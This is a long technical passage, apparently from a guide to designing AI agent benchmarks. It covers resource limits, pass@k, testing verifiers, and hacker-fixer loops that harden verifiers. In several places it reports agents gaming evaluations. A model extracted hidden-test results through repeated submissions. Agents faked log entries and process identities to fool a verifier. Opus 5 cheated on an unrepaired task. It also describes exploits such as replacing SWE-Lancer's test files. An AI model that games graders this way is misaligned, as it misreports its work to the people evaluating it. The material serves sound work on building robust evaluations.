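Token limits need to specify whether they count repeated text. A harness usually resends the earlier conversation to the model at every turn, so most of the tokens in a long trial are repeats. Providers often charge less for these. A limit of ten million tokens could allow much less work if it includes repeats than if it doesn't.

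It is usually best to enforce the limit that matters most to the benchmark's users and record usage in the other units. A second, looser limit can stop trials that the first one misses. SeVerus, for example, stopped an attempt after 5 dollars or four hours, whichever came first.

### What a dollar budget measures

SeVerus's budget let one of its two main models, GPT-6 Luna, work far longer than the other, GPT-6 Sol, because Luna's tokens cost about 18 times less. On 44 levels, at least one attempt by Sol ran out of money. Luna worked on those levels for a median of 79 minutes, at a cost of 73 cents, and solved 16 of them, including six that Sol never solved.

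The two models had the same Reliable Level Score, 35%, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable, because Sol might have gone further with 20 dollars per attempt. The tie is useful to a company that has 5 dollars to spend on each proof, but a researcher who wants to know what Sol can prove at all gets only a lower bound from its score.

Luna never reached the budget, so more money would have done little for it. It ended 101 of its 126 failed attempts itself, although the instructions told it to keep working, and the other 25 ran into the four-hour limit. It abandoned 17 attempts after concluding that the task was impossible, but solved six of those levels in another attempt. Designers should record why each trial ended. If most failures come from hitting a limit, raising it could change the score, but an agent that gives up early probably needs different instructions or is weaker.

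### How scores change with time

To see how much time limits matter, Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 OWE-Bench tasks with shorter limits. The shortest was 1/128 of the normal limit, or less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. Each model had four attempts per task at each shorter limit and eight at the normal one. The table gives the four strongest models' average scores, in per cent, at some of the limits.

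| Share of the full time limit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 1/16 | 21.1 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 1/8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 14.4 |
| 1/4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| 1/2 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 31.6 |
| Full | 44.2 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 41.6 |

All six models scored higher each time the time limit doubled, but their ranking changed. On an eight-hour task, Astra led Fable by more than five points with a one-hour limit, but Fable led by ten points with the full eight hours.

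Both GPT models worked almost to the end of every time limit and often ran commands in the background while they did something else. The Claude models stopped on their own, Fable after 82–88% of the limit and Opus after 60–75%. Stopping early lowered their scores when time was short. Each doubling of the limit added roughly five points for the GPT models, while the gain for the Claude models grew from about two points at the shortest limits to about ten at the longest.

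Even limits of 4 to 18 hours were too short to show the best these models could do. The last doubling of the time limit still added 11 points to Fable's score and 4 to Sol's. Fable's score of 54.6% therefore applies only to one particular limit, and it would probably be higher with more time.

### What the agent is told about its limit

A limit can affect an agent's score even when the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to design an electric aircraft, telling it in some runs that it had four hours and in others eight. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit.

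This is probably because Opus planned its work around the stated limit. The task allows twelve test flights, and Opus used all of them in every run and usually submitted its design soon after the last. It typically made the twelfth flight after 51 minutes when it had four hours, and after 79 minutes when it had eight. In another group of runs with a sixteen-hour limit, Opus spaced the flights much further apart, worked for almost nine hours on average and scored about 11 points higher again.

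Doubling the limit from four to eight hours also raised Opus's score on a storm-surge forecasting task by 7.1 points, although 40 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four. But GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its score didn't change. A longer stated limit can therefore change the gap between two models even if neither runs out of time.

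Agents may obey a limit even if nothing enforces it. The first instructions for SeVerus mentioned a 30-minute limit on thinking, which the harness did not enforce, and some agents stopped because of it. Silva and colleagues removed the limit from the instructions and repeated the runs it could have affected. Designers should check that the limit in the instructions matches the one in the harness, especially after changing either.

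Frequent reminders can do harm. Bercovich describes an experiment in which agents were warned that they had ten minutes left, then five, and started to act irrationally as the end approached. On four OWE-Bench tasks, by contrast, Opus managed its time by reading its deadline in the first or second step and stopping when too little time remained for another change and a full check. It seems safer to state the limit once and give the agent a clock it can consult. If the limit is in tokens or dollars, the harness also has to provide a counter, because the agent can't easily work out how much it has used.

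### Short limits and lost information

Bercovich also objects to artificially short timeouts because, when the only recorded result is "timed out", readers can't tell whether the agent was one command away from a solution or had been stuck since the start. However, Bercovich accepts that there may be a natural point beyond which more reasoning is hopeless.

Partial credit recovers some of this information. When an OWE-Bench run reaches its limit, the harness stops it and the verifier scores the work as it stands. An agent that has made a database twice as fast gets credit for that, even if it was still working on further improvements. Pass-or-fail tasks can't give partial credit, but the designer can still publish the share of trials that ran out of time separately from the share that submitted a wrong answer.

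The time limit must also leave room for unavoidable waiting. Installing Windows XP in Bercovich's task takes 30 to 60 minutes on the simulated machine, however capable the agent is, so the task had a two-hour limit. With a one-hour limit, an agent that made one mistake in the set-up could not have started again. However, the long running time kept the task out of the official Terminal-Bench collection. A designer can time the reference solution to find out how much of the limit is spent waiting, and look for a smaller version of the task if most of it is.

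### One long run or two short ones

A tester with eight hours to spend on a task could give the agent one eight-hour run, or give it two four-hour runs and keep the better result. Cole and colleagues compared these options on five tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in 1,440 runs. They kept whichever of the two shorter runs scored higher on the provided cases, as a user could do without seeing the hidden cases.

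The single long run scored 5.7 points higher than the run chosen from two half-length ones. On average, one half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full one, and choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points. Even a perfect choice, using the hidden scores, would have left the shorter runs 3.4 points behind. The long run's advantage was largest, at 13 points, on a task that involved training a language model. On two other tasks, the two approaches scored about the same.

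This result may not hold for other benchmarks. Cole and colleagues note that on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks that METR uses, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones. Short attempts make sense when an agent tends to commit to a bad approach early and never abandons it, while long ones are better when later work builds on earlier work, as it mostly does in OWE-Bench.

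### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts each command or move that affects the game as one action, and does not count reasoning or tool calls that leave the game unchanged.

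For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among people playing the game for the first time. If the number of players is even, it is the higher of the two middle values. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. This leaves little to gain from trying moves at random until something works.

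A game's score is a weighted average of its levels, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75/15

or about 32%. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

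Counting actions measures how much experience an agent needs to learn a game, but not how much computation it uses. In one experiment in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and it wrote programs that modelled the games and searched for solutions. Such a search can examine thousands of possible moves without taking an action. The people who set the baseline had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats this experiment as a test of the model and its tools together.

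A designer who caps the thinking in each turn to save money may end up paying more. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, for about 26,000 dollars. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and cost almost 50,000 dollars, probably because it needed many more turns.

### Memory as a hidden limit

The harness also limits how much an agent can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the games. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of discarding old messages, used *compaction*, which summarises a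 long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests. ARC Prize now runs models on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

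A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 70.3% score is the one to compare with other models' scores on the same basic harness. The 100% score shows how the model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it, a setup closer to how customers use it.

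Comparing GPT-6.2's 100% with another model's Standard score would credit GPT-6.2 with an advantage that came from the harness. Readers can easily make this mistake because ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists only the 100%. Publishers should name the harness with every score and state what the agent could carry over between turns.

### Limits on graded submissions

A *graded submission* is one that the verifier scores and that can count towards the result. It needs its own limit, because extra attempts raise the score of an agent that is only guessing. If each guess has a chance p of passing and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of n guesses passes is

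1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each guess has a 1% chance of passing, an agent that doesn't understand the tasks would still pass 1% of them with one submission per task, 9.6% with ten and 39.5% with 50.

The danger is greater when the agent learns something from each verdict. Suppose a task has ten true-or-false questions. If the verifier reports only whether all ten answers are right, an agent that guesses needs about 500 submissions on average, because there are 1,024 possible combinations. If the verifier reports how many are right, the agent never needs more than 11. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Designers who give detailed feedback on hidden cases are relying on the agent to use it only for finding mistakes. They can instead give that feedback on the provided cases and withhold the hidden results until the trial is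 over.

A benchmark can let agents submit as often as they like if they never learn their hidden scores. OWE-Bench does this and grades only the last submission, so an agent can save a working version early without getting extra guesses. At half the normal time limit, the typical run submitted between five and nine versions, depending on the model.

Some tasks can't give the agent realistic feedback without running part of the evaluation. The twelve test flights in the aircraft task are a good compromise, since the agent can learn how its design behaves but can't keep adjusting it until it suits the simulator. The final evaluation uses different flight conditions.

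Unlimited checking is fine when only correct submissions can pass. Agents could run SeVerus's proof checker as often as they wanted, because even a guess that passes both of its checks is a valid proof of the right statement. Hidden tests seldom guarantee correctness, so a designer who uses them should normally allow one graded submission per trial.

### Repeated trials and what they measure

Testers often run several trials of each task, which raises the question of how to combine them. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that solves a task with probability p,

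pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If p is 60% and k is 8, pass@8 is 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%. Pass@k suits work where a user can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as searching for a mathematical proof that a program can check. Pass^k is better for work where each failure does damage, such as handling refunds.

Pass@k has the same weakness as repeated graded submissions. An agent that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a pass@50 of 39.5%, even if each trial allows only one submission. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only when lucky guesses are practically impossible. Publishing the average pass rate with it shows readers how many attempts the successes took.

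Pass@k also reflects what a user would get only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% on OWE-Bench, but its best attempt at each task, identified using the hidden scores, averaged 68.3%. When Cole and colleagues picked one of eight attempts by its score on the provided cases, they captured about half the possible gain across all models. The 68.3% shows what Fable can sometimes produce, and a user without the hidden cases should expect less.

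Evaluators have to calculate both measures for each task before averaging. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass rate, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt has the same pass rate, but a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

A tester who has run n trials of a task, with c successes, can estimate both measures by considering every possible group of k trials:

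pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With three successes in eight trials, there are 28 possible pairs. Ten contain no success and three contain two, so pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%, and pass^2 is 3/28, or 11%. Putting 3/8 into the simpler formulas would give 61% and 14%. Those estimates are slightly wrong on average because they treat the observed success rate as exact.

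### Working out the cost

Trials, tasks and limits together determine the bill. One model's full set of OWE-Bench trials with Claude Fable 5.2 cost

26 tasks × 8 trials × 105.08 dollars ≈ 21,900 dollars

The same calculation gives about $48,800 for GPT-6 Astra and $285 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 14 models on the leaderboard cost roughly $216,000 in total.

These figures exclude hardware costs. Seven of the tasks give the agent a graphics processor, and a model's trials on them can use up to 740 processor-hours. At an assumed price of 4 dollars an hour, that adds almost 3,000 dollars. One pass through the tasks can take up to 257 hours, so eight passes run one after another could take 86 days. Running them at the same time avoids the delay, provided the trials don't share a machine and slow each other down.

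Cutting the number of trials is often the least harmful way to save money. Scores on OWE-Bench vary far more between tasks than between trials of the same task, so running four trials instead of eight would probably make the overall score only slightly less certain, at half the cost. The scores for individual tasks would be less reliable, though, and four trials are too few to estimate pass^8. Shortening the time limit also saves money, but it can change the ranking.

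Few developers will submit results to a public benchmark if each one costs 20,000 dollars. Bercovich says that Terminal-Bench needs to keep its cost and technical demands reasonable to have a busy leaderboard. A designer can offer a cheaper subset with its own leaderboard, as long as nobody compares its scores with those from the full benchmark.

### A procedure for setting the limit

1. **Run a pilot with generous limits.** Use several capable agents from different developers, since their working habits differ, and allow several times as long as the task seems to need. Record turns, hours, tokens and dollars for each trial, along with the reason it ended.

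2. **Plot the score against use.** Saving the agent's work at regular intervals gives several points on the curve from a single run. On two OWE-Bench tasks, work saved halfway through a full-length run scored about the same as the result of a half-length run. But this can mislead for agents that plan around the deadline, as Opus did with the aircraft, so it is worth repeating some trials with a shorter stated limit.

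3. **Look for the point where the curve flattens.** Put use on a scale where each step is a doubling, and decide beforehand what counts as flat, for instance a gain of less than two points per doubling. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models spend longer reasoning. If the curves of all the agents do so, set the limit just beyond that point.

4. **Publish the whole curve if it keeps rising.** OWE-Bench's scores were still climbing at the full limit, and the leading model depended on the time allowed. In that case, choose a limit that testers can afford, and report scores at several shorter ones as well.

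5. **Check the trials that reached the limit.** Read a sample from each task. If agents were making steady progress or waiting for a slow program, raise the limit or shrink the task. If they were repeating the same failed idea, the limit is doing its job.

6. **State the limit in the instructions.** Give the exact figure that the harness enforces, explain what happens to unfinished work, and provide a way to check how much remains. Mention any unusual restriction on memory or processing power too.

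7. **Set the number of graded submissions separately.** One per trial is a sensible default. Before allowing more, estimate the chance that a guess passes and calculate what the extra attempts would be worth to an agent that can't do the task.

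## Testing the verifier on right and wrong submissions

A designer can find many of a verifier's mistakes before testing any model, by scoring submissions whose correct verdict is already known. Every task needs at least five:

| Submission | Expected result | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The tests contradict the author's own answer, or the environment is broken |
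| Nothing at all | Fail | The verifier treats missing evidence as success |
| The unchanged starting files | The baseline score, which is a fail on a pass-or-fail task | The tests don't check what the agent was supposed to change |
| A different correct solution | Pass | A check depends on a choice the author happened to make |
| A deliberately damaged solution | Fail | No test covers the damaged part |

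Yin and colleagues had to exclude three faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks from their study. The harness gave full credit when it found no test results to count, so a patch that changed nothing could pass. Testing the verifier with an empty patch would have exposed the fault.

The starting files also have to fail for the right reason. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) made 110 programming tasks by removing features from projects built with Unreal Engine, which is used to make video games. The researchers checked that each starting project could be built and that it then failed the tests for the missing features. If the tests hadn't compiled, the failure wouldn't have shown whether they could detect a missing feature.

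One pass by the reference solution isn't enough, because a tight time or memory limit may stop it on the next run. La and colleagues ran each of their reference solutions twice, and all 220 runs passed. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Eight tasks had allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach, from either the reference solution or a leading model, to finish consistently.

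### Finding other correct solutions

The person who checks the instruction without having seen the tests can also supply correct solutions that the author didn't think of. XLANG, the group behind the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, found several that its verifiers had not allowed for. One task was to join two tables, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second header row, so the verifier had to accept every reasonable treatment of it. XLANG had marked another task, changing a program's background, as impossible, but models did it by installing an extension.

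In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the instruction specified one database language for the query, but the tests were written for another. An agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

Small variations are useful too, and a program can produce many of them. Yin and colleagues made 840 correct submissions by changing only the presentation of a known solution, which helps find verifiers that depend on formatting. They made 504 more that used a different implementation or a different series of actions, which helps find verifiers that depend on method.

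### Damaging solutions on purpose

A *mutant* is a copy of a correct solution with one change meant to break it, such as a reversed comparison or a missing step. Programmers have long used mutants to test their tests. Somebody has to check each mutant, because some changes don't affect what the program does, and the verifier should accept those.

La and colleagues tested their verifiers on 567 mutants from 72 tasks, and the verifiers rejected 550 (97%). The rate would probably be lower on new faults, because La and colleagues had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. A designer can get a less biased estimate by setting some mutants aside until the repairs are finished.

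Mutants also show which tests are worth including. In a multiplayer game, each player's computer keeps its own copy of the game, and the copies have to match. The verifiers caught 65 of the 67 mutants that stopped the copies from matching, but 51 of these 65 failed only the tests that inspected another player's copy. Agents made similar mistakes. Among 348 submissions that passed every test confined to one copy, 64 failed a test that inspected another player's copy. Leaving out these tests would have raised the agents' scores by 3.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

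### Repeatability and correctness

La and colleagues ran 11 combinations of model and harness on the 110 tasks, which gave 1,210 submissions. They then graded every submission again, and no verdict changed. This is good evidence of repeatability, but a verifier with a wrong test would reject the same correct submission both times.

To check the verifier's verdicts, La and colleagues had two experts compare 195 submissions with the task descriptions. The experts upheld every verdict. Both reviewed 30 of the submissions and initially agreed on 27. They settled the other three by discussion, after tracing the disagreements to ambiguous descriptions and uncertainty about how the games behaved.

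The review is strong evidence that the verifiers are mostly right, but weaker than 195 out of 195 suggests, because the submissions came from only 39 tasks and one bad test can affect every submission to its task. If six of the 110 tasks had a faulty verifier, a random choice of 39 would miss all six about 7% of the time. Most of the reviewed submissions were probably also failures, since only 284 of the 1,210 passed, and only a passed submission can be a false pass. A designer mainly worried about gaming should have the experts review extra passes and reach their own verdict before they see the verifier's.

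### How verifier errors distort a score

Let s be an agent's true solve rate, the share of trials in which it really did the task. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong submissions that the verifier accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of right submissions that it rejects. The reported rate is then

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

Suppose an agent truly solves 30% of its tasks, and the verifier has 10% false passes and 5% false fails. The reported rate is

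0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5%

Seven of those 35.5 points come from wrong submissions, so about a fifth of the agent's passes are false. The verifier correctly judges 90% of wrong submissions and 95% of right ones, but the error is still large because most submissions are wrong.

The same verifier scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. An agent that solves nothing scores 10%, while one that solves 90% of the tasks scores 86.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the share of tasks an agent solves, s, equals a/(a + b), where a is the share of wrong submissions the verifier accepts and b is the share of right submissions it rejects. Here the crossover is at about 67%, so agents that solve less than that are scored too high and agents that solve more are scored too low.

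If the error rates are the same for every agent, the order of the agents doesn't change, and the gaps between them just shrink to 85% of their true size. But agents make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a second agent truly solves 35% of the tasks, and its wrong submissions are usually so plainly wrong that the verifier accepts only 2% of them. With the same 5% of false fails, its reported rate is

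0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.02 ≈ 34.6%

The second agent is five points better but scores almost a point lower. An agent that stops as soon as its own tests pass, or that looks for ways to fool the verifier, will tend to have the higher false-pass rate and benefit in this way.

A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards from a reported rate R:

s = (R − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the first agent, this gives (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 30%. The correction works only if the tester has measured the error rates on that agent's own submissions. Rates measured on mutants are not a substitute, because mutants may be easier or harder to catch than an agent's real mistakes.

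### What stronger tests did to SWE-bench

SWE-bench shows how large these distortions can be. Its tests come from the developers who made each repair, and they wrote them to check that repair without considering all the other patches an agent might submit.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests and looked for cases where an agent's accepted patch and the reference solution gave different results. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing values in two lists of numbers. The original test used data with gaps in both lists, so it passed a patch that crashed when only one list had gaps. *UTBoost* found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with too few tests, although 93 professional developers had helped check the collection by hand.

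They also found that the program that reads the test logs had misread test names in more than half of the tasks. Together, the weak tests and the misread logs had let through 345 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and a smaller collection, SWE-bench Lite. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the Verified leaderboard, though most of the changes were small. For example, the top two agents had been 0.8 points apart and were tied after the corrections.

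UTBoost could examine only tasks that some agent had already passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further by generating its own wrong patches. The team first wrote tests for code that the repair affected but the original tests never ran. They then had a model produce wrong patches that passed the original tests, and wrote more tests to reject any that the first additions missed. Of the 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%).

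This time the top agent, TRAE, fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent, took first place even though its score dropped from 77.4% to 65.4%. The new tests rejected 21% of TRAE's passes but only 16% of live-SWE-agent's. The same kind of difference reversed the ranking of the two agents in the example above.

Strengthening tests can also create false fails. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and corrected 53 of the 500 tasks, which had tests that required details of the reference solution. The average drop is 14.6 points with those tasks corrected and 11.2 points with them left out, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. But some of the other rejections are debatable. One issue was a request to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The new test rejected 25 patches because they couldn't handle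 a password stored as a number. A careful programmer would probably have allowed for that, but a reader of the issue might fairly call it an unstated requirement.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for keeping a new test. The reference solution must pass it, at least one mutant that survived the old tests must fail it, and its result must stay the same when the code is rewritten without changing what the code does. The last condition guards against tests that depend on the author's coding style. With 1,014 such tests for 211 tasks, the top ten agents' scores fell by 4.2–9.0%. The size of the inflation is therefore uncertain, but the weakness is widespread, since 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted at least one mutant.

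Making the tasks harder doesn't solve the problem. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, the tests in *SWE-ABS* cut the average score by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

False fails seem to distort rankings less than false passes do. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the 28 repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.958, compared with 0.82 for the top 30 agents in *SWE-ABS*. This is probably because an outdated download or a mismatched instruction blocks nearly every agent, whereas false passes depend on the mistakes each agent makes.

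### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Weak tests are one of many faults a designer has to look for. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. They based it on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, along with earlier reports of faults, good practice in software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

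They then applied it to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Each benchmark got one point for every item it satisfied, and Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. The main faults were these:

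| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Accepted empty responses where the agent should refuse a request. On a few other tasks, accepted any answer that contained the right text somewhere | Up to 40 points too high, of which 38 came from empty responses |
| SWE-bench Verified | Too few tests | Wrong patches passed on 5.2% of tasks |
| KernelBench | Varied the numbers in its test data, but not the data's shape or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
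| WebArena | Ignored irrelevant text in answers, and used a model judge that accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A" | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Relied on a password to protect test files that the agent could replace | A possible 100% with no task solved |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Relied on live websites, whose later changes broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

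Zhu and colleagues put the errors at up to 100% in relative terms. SWE-Lancer is the clearest case, because an agent can earn its whole score there without solving a task, which makes the whole score error. WebArena's error was far smaller.

To show that the checklist can help during development, Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can carry out attacks on web applications. One of the benchmark's checks treated a certain command as having run if it appeared in a database log, which overstated performance by 32.5%. Another counted any contact with a forbidden server as a successful attack, even though agents could reach the server without attacking anything. They noticed this fault because agents consistently passed the check in trial runs. Together, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result.

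### Which flaws have been fixed

Several of the benchmarks on the list now have better versions, and WebArena's is the most thorough. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced the loose text matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer. For tasks that change a website, the verifier now also checks the site's stored data. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the new version no longer uses a model judge. The revision reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent its designers tested.

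*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, improves the original benchmark's tasks, makes its tests more robust, and lists common ways models had gamed it. Some submissions, for instance, called existing library routines instead of containing the new code the task asked for. Checking the output alone can't detect this, so the verifier also has to check which code produced the output.

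τ-bench is only partly repaired. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and recommends a version without them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release, from the company that created the benchmark, corrected wrong answer keys and ambiguous tasks, with help from outside audits. But according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the release of March 2026 still scores airline tasks by the final database and any required output. An idle agent can therefore probably still pass tasks that call for a refusal and no particular output. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a November study, chose the benchmark partly because so many of its tasks call for a refusal, and notes that scoring the outcome and scoring the agent's behaviour give different results there.

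For SWE-bench Verified, the teams behind UTBoost and SWE-ABS have both published their stronger tests, though OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark.

### How well agents write verifiers

Preparing verifiers and test submissions for hundreds of tasks takes a lot of work, so designers will want to give some of it to agents. For VerifierBench, published in October 2026, Yin and colleagues asked agents to write verifiers, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 submissions already known to be right (1,566) or wrong (3,427). The agents saw the instruction and the environment but not the submissions.

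Each verifier's score is the percentage of right submissions it accepts plus the percentage of wrong ones it rejects, minus 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, when all 19 models used the same harness. Its verifiers rejected 94.6% of wrong submissions but accepted only 67.4% of right ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 on its developer's harness, compared with 54.0 on the shared one.

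In the records of nine models, 88–96% of the false fails came from verifiers that rejected every submission to their task. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra wrote such a verifier for about a third of the 222 tasks. These verifiers are easy to catch by running the reference solution, which they also reject.

The agents could also test their verifiers, but often did so badly. Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers that imposed requirements the task didn't have. For eight of them, the agent had never seen a correct solution pass. For the other eight, the agent's test solutions happened to satisfy the mistaken requirement. One of these verifiers rejected any repair that changed files in a certain folder, although the task allowed such changes, and the agent had tested it only with repairs elsewhere.

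Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a verifier to the instruction or the rules, then testing it with one solution that differs in a way the task permits and another that breaks the requirement. Agents could run code in the task environment only 20 times while writing a verifier, and the paper suggests that they save some of those runs for these tests. GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks at a high reasoning setting and on four tasks at a low setting, but its overall score was nearly the same at both.

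The test submissions included 798 attacks designed to get wrong work accepted by exploiting gaps in the checks, faking signs of success or interfering with the verifier. On programming tasks, the verifiers written by 17 of the 19 models accepted essentially none of the attacks. Yet those models' scores on the same tasks ranged from 76.9 down to −25.9, which is worse than always giving the same verdict. A verifier can resist attacks by rejecting almost everything, so a designer should report both how many attacks it stopped and how many correct solutions it accepted.

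## Attacking and repairing the benchmark before release

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tested its tasks before release by having an agent try once to exploit each one, and people read the transcripts. Later audits still found that agents could hack at least 13 of the 89 tasks, and perhaps as many as 47.

One attack per task is too few, and a repair that stops one exploit often leaves others open, as BenchJack's repeated attacks on patched benchmarks showed. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (June 2026) therefore had language models repeatedly attack and repair each verifier. Zeng and colleagues published a stronger version of the method in October. Terminal-Bench now uses an early version of the method to check its tasks.

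### The hacker-fixer loop

The loop gives a model three separate roles. The *hacker* tries to earn the score without doing the task, the *fixer* repairs the verifier, and the *solver* does the task honestly. The solver first attempts the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the loop skips the task, because nobody could tell later whether a repair had made it impossible. Each round then has three steps:

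1. **Attack.** The hacker gets up to three attempts. Before each new attempt, it can read summaries of the ones that failed.
2. **Repair.** The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier or the environment. It can't change the instruction or the reference solution. If it decides that the hacker actually did the task, it changes nothing.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task with the repaired verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. Otherwise the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

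The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds.

A task that Zeng and colleagues took from SETA, a large collection of machine-written command-line tasks, shows why several rounds are necessary. The agent had to repair a program that manages several worker processes. The program should ask the workers to shut down, wait, and then force any that ignore the request to stop. Each repair exposed another assumption in the verifier:

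| Round | What the verifier trusted | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log entries, as proof that the workers had shut down | Watch the processes themselves, and collect only the manager program |
| 2 | The stubborn worker to stay as the designer wrote it | Check that it keeps running until just before the deadline |
| 3 | A process's name, as proof of what it was | Check how each worker responds to signals and cleans up |
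| 4 | A process that behaved like a worker to be the original one | Run the manager under an account that can't change the workers |

In the fifth round, all three attacks failed. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired task with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one in the loop, and let it read the verifier. Opus 5 had cheated successfully in all three attempts on the original task, but it failed in all three on the repaired one, which it could still solve honestly every time.

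### Why the hacker reads the verifier

The hacker can read the verifier's source code, which an agent in a normal trial usually can't. This partly makes up for using a weak model, because the code lets this year's model find some of the weaknesses that next year's models would find.

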